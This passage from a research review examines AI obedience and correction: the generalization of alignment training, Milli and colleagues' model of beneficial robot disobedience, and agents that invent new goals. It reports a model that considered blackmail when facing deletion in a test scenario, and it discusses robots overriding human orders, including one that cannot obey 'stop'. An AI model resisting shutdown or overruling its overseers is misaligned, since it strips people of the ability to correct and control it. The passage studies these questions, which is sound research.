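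Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues found particular kinds of training that carried over to particular tests after other kinds had failed, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Anyone planning to rely on a correction should therefore expect it to generalize poorly until a test shows otherwise.

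All of this research trained models on text that researchers and other models had prepared in advance, and nobody corrected the model in conversation and explained why. A live test could have some people tell a gripper "don't water the lamp" and others add that water damages electrical things. A third group would add an irrelevant remark of the same length, to test whether the reason matters or just the extra words. The experimenters would then add a radio and a wooden chair, which water would not damage in the same way. A gripper that had learned the reason would avoid the radio but not the chair.

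### When disobedience serves people better

After the advice training, one of Anthropic's models faced a scenario in which the company planned to wipe it. It considered blackmail, rejected it as unethical and decided to comply, giving as its reason that the order was legitimate because the company's leaders had approved it. That is a good outcome for control, but the model might act differently if it considered an order illegitimate.

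Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that some disobedience can be useful. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In their model, a person knows what is valuable and a robot does not. At each step, the person orders an action $o$ and the robot chooses an action $a$, which may be different. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes:

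$$P(o) \propto e^{Q(o)/\beta}$$

Here $Q(o)$ is the value of the ordered action. When $\beta$ is close to zero the person almost always gives the best order, and when $\beta$ is very large the orders are random. The robot uses the orders to infer what the person values, then takes the action that looks best. Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as

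$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(a) - R(o)],$$

the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying.

Suppose the right action is worth 1, every other action is worth 0, and the person orders the right one 90% of the time. An obedient robot earns 0.9 on average. A robot that has learned what the person values earns 1, because it ignores the 10% of orders that are mistakes. It obeys 90% of the time, and its advantage over the obedient robot is 0.1. If the person were wrong 30% of the time, the advantage would eventually reach 0.3, but the robot would take longer to reach it because the orders would be less informative.

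Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. The best robot can always follow the order, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. It obeys every time only if the person never makes a mistake.

The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people might care about. Without one, a robot that tries to be helpful can end up unable to obey "stop". In a simplified version of an example by Milli and colleagues, a gripper models only soil moisture and can add water to a plant, remove water or do nothing. Someone orders it to do nothing because a child is reaching into the pot. The gripper prefers to add water if it thinks moisture is good and to remove water if it thinks moisture is bad, so it ignores the order unless it is completely indifferent to moisture.

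In simulations, robots that were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still gained from their autonomy. Giving a robot too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

A robot can also test whether its model of human values is missing something. In a method from Milli and colleagues, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any values it can represent would explain each one. If too many orders cannot be explained this way, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. This raised its reward when features were missing from the model and did not lower it when none were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

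Their analysis assumes that a person keeps giving orders of the same quality however often the robot ignores them. But Krening found that people became more frustrated and uncertain when the agent followed their advice only some of the time, because it seemed to disregard them. In the second study with Feigh, people also got worse results from the agents that frustrated them more. A robot that overrules one order in ten, correctly each time, may therefore still earn less reward overall if its partner starts giving worse orders or gives up.

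That agent disobeyed at random, though, and people might accept a refusal that makes sense to them. If the car told its owner why it had kept the child from driving, the owner would probably be grateful. Language could help by letting the robot explain a refusal and the person overrule it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) introduces a benchmark for ethical disobedience, so researchers are starting to test refusals. Experimenters could add a few mistaken orders to the fair comparison and count separately how often each gripper resists bad orders and good ones.

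### Agents that keep adding goals

An agent that sets its own goals makes these tests harder, because it may invent a goal after the test is over. If IMAGINE's partner could ban "grow red lamp", the agent could still swap the colour and invent "grow blue lamp". The partner would have to notice each new goal and ban it too.

The more an agent can discover for itself, the harder it is to predict its later behavior by testing its current goals. Designers can avoid this by limiting the goals an agent can pursue, though that also limits what a partner can teach it. An engineer could check all 35 of DECSTR's goals, but not every goal that LMA3 might write.

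Sigaud and colleagues accept that people can influence such an agent without fully controlling it, as they do a child. Citing research on children, they say a tutor has to draw a child away from its own goals towards the tutor's, and then keep the child committed to them. In their checklist, they credit the partner in Help Me Explore with managing the agent's motivation this way. But the experiments by Akakzia and colleagues, in which GANGSTR succeeded with very few interventions, don't show whether it would give up a goal it already had, because it pursues every proposal immediately.

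Influence may be enough for an agent that stacks blocks in a simulation, but a household robot also needs some firm limits. A designer could let it invent and try out goals in a simulation but require it to ask a person before pursuing a new kind of goal in the kitchen. The robot would then discover less in the real world, and someone would have to spend time answering its questions. Giving the robot reasons for corrections could reduce that work, because "water damages electrical things" covers lamps of every colour, including ones the robot hasn't yet thought of watering. Experimenters could check this by letting the robot invent goals for another month after a correction, then testing it on the new goals.
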